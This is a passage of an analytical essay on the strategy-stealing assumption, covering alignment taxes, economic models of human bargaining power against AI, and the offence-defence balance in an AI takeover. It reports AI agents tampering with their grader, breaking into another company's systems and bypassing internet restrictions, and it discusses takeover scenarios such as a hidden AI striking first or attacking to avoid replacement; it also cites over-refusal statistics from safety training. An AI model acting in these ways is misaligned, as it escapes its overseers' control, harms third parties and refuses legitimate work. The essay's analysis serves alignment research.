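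Christiano seems to have had something similar in mind. When Dai asked what an aligned AI would do for its user, Christiano said he was thinking of something like making the user money and then making sure the user stays in control of the company and its profits, rather than a narrow instruction such as starting a car company. An AI that earned a fortune but let the user lose control of it would have failed at this task. On that view, a firm whose AI systems ignore the shareholders has an ordinary alignment problem.

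Good advice is of limited use to someone who cannot act on it. For example, a worker whose only asset was their labor would get accurate warnings but have little to bargain with.

Assistants could also each serve their owner well and together produce a result that nobody likes. A factory owner's assistant may be right to recommend replacing the staff if every competitor is about to do the same. The assistants could try to negotiate an agreement among the competitors, but it would be worth joining only if it bound most of them.

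Votes and property rights also have value only while officials and soldiers respect them. If AI runs the tax office and the army, that value depends on whose instructions the AI follows. It could be perfectly aligned with the government and do nothing for the citizens.

Carlsmith thought the clearest way to express the fear behind papers like *Gradual Disempowerment* was to say that some values are a handicap in competition even when AI serves them faithfully. For instance, someone who refuses to break certain moral rules may lose to someone who has no such rules. This version of the worry can hold even if ownership doesn't fail. The other rejoinders depend on ownership failing, and the reply to them is strongest for people who already own a good deal and live under a government that protects it.

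### When machines are stronger than people

Without that protection, people might have only what the machines had reason to leave them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argued that this could be more than one might expect. He imagined a superintelligence that wants people's zinc and gives no weight to human welfare. If a government can punish theft, and punishing it costs less than tolerating it, the machine buys the zinc. Thompson then removed people's protections one at a time.

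Suppose that no government can punish the machine and people have nowhere to go. It can seize everything now and gain S, but people will then produce less, and it will get only s in each later period. Or it can take a moderate amount T every period. Taxing people is better for it than plundering them if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it taxes people as long as δ is at least one half. Thompson expected a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough, and warned that deliberately building short-sighted AI for safety might therefore backfire. The same inequality applies when there are several rival superintelligences and people respond to plunder by moving part of their production to another one's territory.

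In Thompson's last game, the machine has only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. The machine then pays people in advance for the zinc it wants if it is patient enough, and ignores them otherwise.

None of this preserves a proportional share. Under taxation, the machine decides how much people keep, and it leaves them enough that producing is still worthwhile. The games also assume that human production is worth having. In the taxation game, the machine cannot remove the people and mine the zinc itself.

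Thompson defended this with comparative advantage, the principle that a less able worker is still worth employing when the more able one has better things to do. But workers need land, food and energy, and those resources could be used to run more machines instead. The economics writer Noah Smith uses comparative advantage to argue that people may keep well-paid jobs, but Mohseni (2026) noted in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that Smith makes an exception for this case. If energy can be turned into computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable.

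Mohseni's own model shows how much human work would have to be worth. People and an AI divide one unit of resources, and people need a share x to be as well off as they were before AI. In the formula Mohseni used for calculations, x is 10% if AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help.

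An AI that doesn't care about people gains at most 1 − θ of its output from their cooperation, so it won't give up more than that fraction of the resources. People who need 10% of the resources could come out ahead at θ = 0.8, where the AI would give up to 20%, but not at θ = 0.95, where it would give up at most 5%. The AI's raw capability doesn't affect this limit, because it raises output with and without people in the same proportion. Even when θ is low, people aren't guaranteed a good deal, because a strong bargainer only has to offer them slightly more than they would have if talks failed, and that could be less than they had before AI.

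People can also gain leverage by being able to damage the AI's output. Once it is fully independent, they would need to be able to destroy more than a fraction x of what it can produce, which gets harder as it produces more. Without that leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni represented this by a weight α between 0 and 1 that the AI puts on human welfare, and proved that a fully independent AI needs

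α ≥ κx/(κx + b),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and b, about 0.63 in Mohseni's formula, is human welfare before AI. With x at 10%, the minimum is 0.61 when κ is 10 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units for comparing paperclips with human welfare, as Mohseni acknowledged. The trend towards perfect alignment assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable. It also assumes that resources don't become more productive in human hands as quickly as they do for the AI. If they did, x would shrink as κ grew and the requirement would level off.

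Most of the model sets humanity against a single AI population, whereas in Christiano's example nearly all the AI is working for somebody. Mohseni's result about competition between AI systems is closer to that example. If systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, one that gives people 10% loses ground to one that gives them nothing, unless the expected penalty for giving nothing is at least as large. Monitors who catch half of the offenders would have to confiscate at least 20% of their resources. If the monitors are themselves drawn from the AI population, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread, and beyond a certain point the misaligned systems take over. (Owners who reinvested everything would mostly avoid this disadvantage, since it comes from what people take out.)

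Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, found a way for helpful AI to win such a contest. Related AI systems share software and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. If people repair only the systems that have helped them, helping people works as insurance against these failures. Lo and Zhao calculated that if people recognise helpful systems perfectly and the systems cannot repair themselves, the level of helpful behaviour favoured by natural selection is p/c, where p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and deployment, and c is the fraction of its resources that a system gives up by helping. If p is 2% and c is 5%, that level is 40%.

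This figure falls quickly if people make mistakes about which systems to repair, or if the systems can repair themselves. If people repair 90% of helpful systems but also 10% of unhelpful ones, Lo and Zhao's formula gives 28%, and it gives zero if accuracy is below about 78%. Even with perfect accuracy, selection stops favouring any help once the systems can repair themselves about 41% as well as people can. Regular rewards that make up for what the systems lose by helping would solve the problem, but people have to keep providing them.

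People may not keep up the careful repair either. Telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, so selection among humans can favour people who don't make that effort. In the model, AI systems that can outgrow humanity without its help may keep doing useful things for people but still do enough harm to drive the human population towards zero. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, this can't happen if the systems can't repair themselves at all, because the systems then decline along with the people who maintain them.

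Lo and Zhao also studied direct control and found that penalties work only within a range. Weak penalties don't deter, and when evaluation is imperfect, very strong ones make evading detection more worthwhile than complying. They pointed to a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. This fits their model's prediction about evasion but doesn't test the evolutionary mechanism. The model reduces human interests to population growth and leaves out courts, elections and property, so it offers little evidence on whether owners could enforce their claims.

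The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, if everyone accepts a common legal system. Mohseni replied that once people have no leverage of their own, either another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself would have to enforce the law, so people would again be relying on alignment. In Christiano's example, the 99 groups do have aligned AI that could protect their property. Owning flexible influence would then be enough if their AI was capable enough to restrain the unaligned AI.

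## Alignment taxes and competitiveness

An aligned AI can restrain an unaligned one only if it is about as capable, and nobody knows whether it will be. Christiano thought a shortfall in capability was the most important way for strategy-stealing to fail. He gave the extreme case of a world where every smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Building a very smart AI would then be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips, but nobody else could steal it. The 99 human groups could either compete using their own brains or hand their resources to machines that would turn those resources into paperclips.

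The failure can also be partial, if aligned AI exists but is slower, more expensive or less skilled than unaligned AI. The groups can still copy everything the unaligned AI does, but each copy does slightly worse than the original, so the symmetry behind the 99% figure no longer holds. People may also decline to use the weaker product. In a comment on his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to some unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". He thought this could happen even if the world understood alignment, because plenty of people might not be trying to achieve it.

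Dai suspected that the kind of AI Christiano wanted to build would always be at a disadvantage. That AI is corrigible, meaning that it leaves its users in control and helps them correct it. But people make mistakes about their own long-term interests, and an AI that defers to them will go along with those mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Christiano replied that his AI would act on what its users would want on reflection, and that it would use everything unaligned AIs know to judge which resources are worth having. Dai thought he was using "preferences" in two senses, a narrow one (such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday) when he argued that the AI was safe, and a much broader one when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only steps in training a more capable one. It is still unclear whether that training would work.

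### What counts as a tax

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of building aligned rather than unaligned AI. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, described three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. Leike suggested measuring it by the extra computing power that the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure was 40%, but that counts the first answer, which the unaligned model has to write too.)

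A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that tax doesn't depend on model size, so it becomes a smaller share of development cost as models grow.

The third kind of alignment tax is delay. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in about three months. He warned that this progress might not last, because more capable models will need new methods once people struggle to judge their work.

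Customers notice a performance tax every time they use the product. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. But the tax can be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, because the original hadn't been trained to help them.

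All three taxes come from getting an AI to pursue a given goal. Carlsmith distinguished them from a tax that comes from the content of the goal, such as the disadvantage of having moral scruples. Better training methods could eliminate the first kind of tax without reducing the second.

Some goals may also be harder to train an AI system to pursue than others. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This takes many scores, which a computer can easily provide if the goal is clicks or paperclips, because it can count them. It might take years to find out whether a piece of advice was good for someone, and people might still disagree. Scores for goals like that are slower and more expensive to collect, and less accurate, and the system learns from their errors too.

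In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason well and behave safely at the same time. They could check a mathematical answer against the known solution and a computer program by running it, but to score safety they needed a second language model as a judge and another to write guidelines for judging each harmful request.

This needn't be much of a handicap in gathering resources, because humans can count money as easily as a paperclip maximiser can. But Christiano's instruction to his AI was to make the user money and to make sure the user stays in control of it. A bank balance is enough to check the first part, but checking control is much harder, and training a system only on the balance gives it no incentive to keep the user in control.

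### One-off losses and compounding losses

Whether a small tax matters depends mainly on whether it compounds, like the gap between the two investors who doubled and tripled their money. Suppose human resources grow at a rate g and the unaligned AI's at a slightly higher rate, g + d. After t years,

humans' resources ÷ AI's resources = (starting ratio) × exp(−dt).

The common growth rate g cancels out, so only the gap matters. If humans start with 99 times as much as the AI, the two sides are equal when 99 × exp(−dt) = 1, which gives

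t = ln(99)/d ≈ 4.6/d.

The AI catches up in about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point, and in 46 years if it is ten. In the ten-point case, the humans are down to 1% after another 46 years.

The table compares these cases with one in which humans lose half their wealth at the start, but the rest then grows as fast as the AI's.

| Handicap | Human share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
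|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of human resources destroyed once | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Growth one point slower | 98.9% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 40.0% |
| Growth ten points slower | 97.3% | 40.0% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |

Destroying half of human resources is a catastrophe for the people involved, but it barely changes their share.

If a 10% performance tax slows human growth by a tenth, its effect depends on how fast the economy is growing. When the AI's resources grow by 5% a year, the gap in growth rates is half a percentage point, and the AI takes about 920 years to catch up. When they grow by 100% a year, the gap is ten points and catching up takes 46 years. A tax that would be harmless in today's economy could therefore be serious in one that AI had made much faster.

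The effect of delay depends on whether it recurs. If humans miss one year of 30% growth, their share falls from 99% to about 98.7% and stays there. If they lose a year with every new generation of AI, the losses compound. Development costs also depend on recurrence. They would be a one-time expense if a single method worked for all future systems, but a permanent expense if each generation needed a new one.

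The formula assumes that both sides reinvest everything, the gap never changes and resources never run out. Growth must eventually slow, possibly before the AI catches up. With a gap of one percentage point, humans would also have centuries to notice the problem and fix it.

### Measured taxes

Most measurements so far are of performance taxes on fairly small models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals. The share of harmful test questions that it answered fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. The performance tax was large, as the model's average accuracy in mathematics and science fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that the underlying model scored before it learned to reason. The development tax was close to zero, because the training took ten minutes on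 eight processors.

Huang and colleagues also tried examples in which the refusal came after a long chain of reasoning. Accuracy then fell only to 56.3%, but the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful questions.

Training on the longer examples lowered a different model's score on a science test by only one point. A related model had written those examples, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training does less damage when the text resembles what the model would have written itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 7-billion-parameter model reword the safety examples before training on them. Training on the original short refusals reduced its reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded ones reduced it only to 48.7%. The model gave safe answers 96.3%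 of the time with the reworded refusals, compared with 99.5% with the originals. On another set of examples, which had done less damage, rewording recovered only 3.4 points.

Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure instead. At each step, they worked out which small adjustment to the model would most improve safety, s, and which would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflicted, so that the dot product s·r was negative, they replaced s with

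s − (s·r / |r|²) r,

which removes the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. If there was no conflict, they left s alone. They proved that the safety adjustments then do no harm to reasoning as long as the steps are very small. With larger steps some harm is possible, and their upper limit on it grows with the square of the step size.

They described this as effectively eliminating the safety tax, and they came close on benchmark scores. Average scores on general tasks rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model but fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A 671-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had defined the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance, but "inevitable" now looks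 too strong.

But the safety training also made the smaller model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Its refusal rate on these requests rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and to 47.7% without extra training to prevent this. Mathematics tests don't measure that loss, but customers would notice it. Leike gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious restrictions got in the way of some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer restrictions became more popular, though he noted that they differed in other ways too.

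These experiments are also about refusing harmful requests, which isn't what Christiano meant by alignment. A model that refuses its user may be protecting other people, but it isn't doing what that user wants. The results show that adding a second aim to a model's training can impose a large tax and that researchers can reduce it. They are weak evidence about the tax on making a very capable AI loyal to the people it works for.

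The accuracy lost by making a model's reasoning readable is more relevant to that problem, because an AI is easier to supervise when people can follow how it reaches its decisions. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model write out its reasoning, cut the text off partway, and asked three other models to finish it. The first model earned a reward whenever the others reached the same answer, whether or not the answer was correct. After this training, the model more often mentioned when a hint from the user had changed its answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points in one model and 2.2 in another.

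Sivakumaran and colleagues then added separate training on the final answers alone. The models kept most of the improvement in honesty about hints and became more accurate than they were at the start, by 1.8 points in the first model. Measured against the starting model, the tax is negative, but in a competitive market the right comparison is a model that a rival could train for accuracy while ignoring readability. Models trained that way scored about one point higher on average than the readable version of the first model and one and a half points higher than that of the second, so the tax is fairly small.

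### Automated alignment research

AI could reduce the tax by doing alignment research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked whether models that already help to build their successors could give alignment research a similar boost. Leike had pointed out that AI used for alignment research could be very inefficient and still worth using, because it doesn't have to compete for customers. If the alignment work on a new model would normally be 1% of the model's development cost, a 1,000% tax on the AI doing that work raises the figure to only 11%.

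*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems that existing tests can measure, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve several safety scores at once without making the trained models much less capable overall. Their best methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted, and also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents' methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to design methods for the same tests.

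Anthropic reports that its Claude model closed an average of 85% of the gap between a small model's original score on deception and a perfect score, while six human researchers closed 20%. But Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the humans had to design a method without repeated trials. Some of Claude's advantage therefore probably came from repeated attempts rather than better ideas, though cheap repeated attempts may be enough to lower a development tax.

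*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this kind of research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear test of success, so AI agents might make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned a system when they hadn't. The warning applies less to the ten problems in the Claude experiments, which the researchers chose because tests for them already exist, than to the systems Christiano was worried about, where the AI may know things its trainers can't check.

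### Who pays

In a 2020 talk, Christiano distinguished between reducing an alignment tax and getting people to pay it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares this with climate change, where engineers try to make clean energy cheap and governments try to stop people polluting. The essay argues that most people would choose aligned AI if it were as profitable as unaligned AI, since hardly anyone wants humanity to go extinct. Until it is as profitable, somebody has to accept the cost of choosing it.

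Companies are reluctant to accept an alignment tax unless their competitors do too, as Leike's argument about competitive markets would suggest. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

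Two companies did pause some training later that year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Dropping the promise hadn't ruled out pausing.

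In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company was halting other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Days later, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

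These companies voluntarily accepted delay, Leike's third tax. But they acted after visible failures, and the pauses that had ended by early October had lasted only weeks. They also had commercial reasons, since few customers want an agent that might break into another company. There would be much less pressure to stop a system that did excellent work for customers while quietly serving its developer's rivals, or itself. Not every company waited. Google announced its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

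Rules could require every company to take precautions, so that none loses customers by being careful. OpenAI asked for binding national rules in September, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. But the accord that the American government and six technology companies signed later that month, described by NDTV Profit in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, was voluntary. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force, so a company that found the controls too expensive could abandon them.

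Even a binding rule requiring aligned AI would remove the disadvantage only between companies that obey it. An unaligned AI that already held 1% of the world's resources wouldn't bear the alignment tax, and neither would a developer in a country without the rule. The groups with aligned AI that held the other 99% would still grow more slowly than these competitors. Rules therefore help most before an unaligned competitor exists, by making it less likely that anyone builds one. Research that lowers the tax also helps afterwards.

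## Attack, defence and human fragility

An unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources doesn't need to outgrow the holders of the other 99% if it can destroy them using few resources. The 99 human groups in Christiano's example could copy an attack, but retaliating wouldn't restore what they had lost. The argument that copying preserves shares therefore also has to assume that a small holder of resources can't easily destroy a large one.

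### What defence costs

The offence-defence balance is military scholars' term for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. For the 99 groups it is easier to use the inverse, c, which is the amount a defender must spend to cancel one dollar of attack. In the example above, c is one third.

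Suppose the AI has one unit of resources and humans have 99. Humans must keep c units in defence to be safe even if the AI puts everything into an attack. If c is 50, that is just over half of what they own.

Actually attacking would still be a bad deal for the AI if the defence held. At c = 50, the attack would use up everything the AI had and about half of what humans had, so the human share would rise. The AI does better by waiting. Its computers and factories can earn money and still be available for an attack later, whereas shelters and missiles earn nothing. Suppose the AI's resources grow at a rate g, and human resources outside defence grow at the same rate. For every unit the AI holds, humans then miss out on gc units of growth a year, so after t years

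human resources ÷ AI's resources = 99 − gct.

Once this ratio falls to c, a full defence requires everything humans have. The table shows how long the ratio takes to reach c if g is 5% a year.

| Cost of cancelling one unit of attack (c) | Human resources in defence at the start | Years until defence takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3% | About 5,900 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,960 |
| 10 | 10% | 178 |
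| 50 | 51% | About 20 |
| 99 | 100% | 0 |

These figures are pessimistic in assuming that humans do nothing about the AI except guard against it, and that nothing they buy for defence has another use. But they show that an AI could gain on humans without ever attacking. (It could also use the same danger as a threat in bargaining.)

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They are best off when defence is easy, because a small army can then deter an attack. They are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is more likely but also quicker and smaller, which is not reassuring if a quick war could kill everyone.

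### When both sides spend more

The table treats c as fixed, but it can depend on how much the two sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and software attacks in which the attacker and defender both increase their spending in proportion. In these models, the extra spending helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once spending is high enough.

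Their software model starts with a system that has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random. The defender separately finds D and repairs them, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. Until one side has found everything, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

If there are ten flaws to find and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker can expect to find 1.6 flaws that the defender has missed when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. The number rises and then falls because the two sides mostly find different flaws at low effort, but the defender misses very few at high effort.

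Borders work in a similar way. In 1940 Germany invaded France by going around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France hadn't extended along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap, and the extra German troops would have had no easy route into France.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's examples assume that attackers and defenders make equal efforts, but humans with 99% of the resources could search for flaws 99 times as hard as the AI. In a system with 1,000 flaws, an attacker who matches the defenders' effort can expect to find up to 250 usable flaws. If the defenders search 99 times as hard and share what they find, the attacker can expect at most about 2.5. Even that may be too many, since one flaw can be enough to break in. The defenders are safe only when they have found almost every flaw, and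 the model ignores the flaws that new software keeps adding. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) also points out that defence has the long-run advantage only if companies invest in it.

Missile defence is probably an exception to the pattern. Defenders may never be able to fill the air around a ship with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe used a standard formula for the expected number of hits,

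Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. If both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles hit. A small attacker still does badly, though. With ten interceptors per missile, each with an even chance of success, only about one missile in a thousand gets through. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently, so a trick that fooled all of them would ruin the defence however many there were.

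### Cyberattacks in 2026

Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools for finding software flaws might help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. They were unsure even about the short run, because automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw both sides know about is no use to the attacker. In 2019 people could still find flaws the tools missed.

AI systems have since become much better at attack. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks these AI systems could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models then beat that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately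 planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that they succeeded in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time.

A typical success with the newer of the two models cost only $168 in computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This isn't enough to calculate c, because AISI didn't measure the cost of stopping the attack. The network had no security team, the researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.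 But AISI considered its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Defenders have gained too. An NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* described the government finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to find. But defenders still have to repair a flaw after finding it, while an attacker with the same tool can use it immediately. The model of random flaws treats finding and repairing as one step, yet in December the NCSC was still urging organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days.

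None of this shows that defenders gain as much as attackers. According to Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, the NCSC thought in July that advanced AI could shift the balance towards attackers. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage will shift to what people can still add, such as niche skills or insider access.

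*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that deciding which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the sensible policy is to push it towards defence in either case. That is reasonable advice for governments, but whether the strategy-stealing assumption holds depends on which side is favoured. The assumption may still hold if cyberattack has a moderate advantage, because an unaligned AI also runs on computers, which the 99 groups can attack with the same methods.

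### Why people are easier to threaten

People can't respond in kind to a biological attack by an AI, because they need breathable air, food, water and freedom from disease, and a computer doesn't. An unaligned AI could spread a pathogen or ruin harvests without endangering itself. An aligned AI of equal ability could design the same pathogen, but releasing it would harm people and not the unaligned AI.

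Costs also seem to favour the attacker. A pathogen copies itself, so infecting a billion people need not cost much more than infecting a thousand, but the cost of protecting people rises roughly with their number. Defenders may not be able to make up the difference with better AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a very capable protein-prediction system that can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Finding something that harms the body may be easier than finding something that undoes the harm.

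Defenders don't always need a cure, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their idea of covering every point of attack suggests blocking the routes into the human body. There are only a few of these routes, while there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one. Good enough air filters, for example, would stop an airborne germ that nobody had seen before. The main difficulty is protecting billions of people before they know they need it.

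There is little evidence on how close AI is to making such attacks easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work and found no significant benefit on its primary measure. This is mildly reassuring, because an AI without robots would need people to carry out its instructions. But the trial used models from mid-2025 and didn't test experienced biologists, whom an unaligned AI with money could hire while hiding the purpose of their work.

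Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on electricity, cooling and a long supply chain for chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. People lived for most of history without the electricity that computers constantly need. An AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories might soon stop working itself. In the terms of Mohseni's model, it would lose everything it couldn't produce without human help.

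This protection weakens as robots take over the work. It is also awkward to use, because cutting off all power would hurt the 99 groups as well as the unaligned AI. The groups rely on their own AI, and a modern city can't feed itself for long without electricity. They would therefore have to find the specific computers the unaligned AI runs on. Unlike people, it can keep copies of itself elsewhere.

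Christiano suggested an extreme remedy, storing people somewhere safe and reviving them once the danger has passed. Their aligned AI could compete in the meantime without having to keep the Earth habitable. If this were possible, protecting people would take resources, but human fragility wouldn't be a permanent disadvantage. But nobody knows how to do it, and the people in storage couldn't correct their AI if it turned out to be badly aligned. Sealed shelters with their own air and food would be more modest and might prevent extinction, but they would leave most people outside.

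### Striking first

Good defences are useful only if they are in place when the attack comes. Garfinkel and Dafoe credited the political scientist Robert Jervis with observing that attack can be easy either because spending on it achieves more than spending on defence, or because whoever moves first gains an advantage. They followed Glaser and Kaufmann in treating first-strike advantage as a separate subject. A world in which c is small could therefore still be dangerous if an attack could succeed before anyone had paid for the defences.

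If an unaligned AI stays hidden until it strikes, and the strike kills its opponents or disables their computers, the opponents can't copy the strike afterwards. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that everyone acts at once.

The usual reply is that humans could strike first too. Suppose there are a hundred players, 99 of them human groups, all equally able and willing to destroy the others and equally likely to move first. The expected human share is still 99%, but only because there is a 99% chance that some human group kills or subdues everyone else, which is not the outcome Christiano meant his example to illustrate.

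An unaligned AI with 1% of resources probably has well over a 1% chance of moving first. Humans may not know that it exists. Most people would also refuse to kill billions of others to secure their own position, and a human group that released a pathogen would have to protect its own members from it.

An AI might also attack before it was strong enough to win. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether defensive AI could stop a takeover, gives several reasons. If the AI expects its developer to shut it down, even a small chance of success may be better than none. It may also overestimate itself, or want something short of world domination. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act at its first opportunity. Early attempts would fail more often, and humans who saw one fail would learn that they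 had an opponent. But it would be reckless to rely on this, since an early attempt could still kill a great many people.

### Stopping the attack beforehand

Humans may be able to prevent a strategy they can't copy, because they only have to deny the AI something it needs, rather than roughly match its performance at the same activity. They can't usefully copy the release of a pathogen, for example, but they can guard laboratories, check orders for synthetic DNA and watch for unexplained outbreaks. They also own most of the world's computers and power stations, so they can refuse to let an unidentified system use them.

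A large share of resources makes it easier to prevent attacks. The owners of 99% of the world's computers can agree to inspect one another's, while a group with the other 1% can't inspect the rest. Prevention could also take far fewer resources than defence. If an attack has ten necessary steps, blocking any one of them stops it, whereas an unprotected population has to survive whatever the last step produces.

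If an attacking AI has many routes, humans have to block all of them, and a single careless laboratory or data centre may be enough for the AI to succeed. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* warns against assuming that cheaper and better defensive technology will by itself give defenders an advantage.

Law may also restrict the defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an aligned AI answers to people who can be sued or prosecuted. It might detect an unaligned system on another company's computers but have no right to break in and shut it down. The unaligned AI has no such restriction. Governments could create an authority with the power to act, much as police can enter a building with a warrant, but they would have to do so before the emergency. Approval would also have to be quick, since an attack could be over in an hour.

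## Threats, gambles and wasteful races

An AI that could destroy much of what humans own might gain more by threatening to do it. Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed total, so it doesn't cover such threats. Even a small player has bargaining power if it can shrink the total.

Christiano imagined a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and 1% hold another, Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. He thought the X-agents could not copy this threat.

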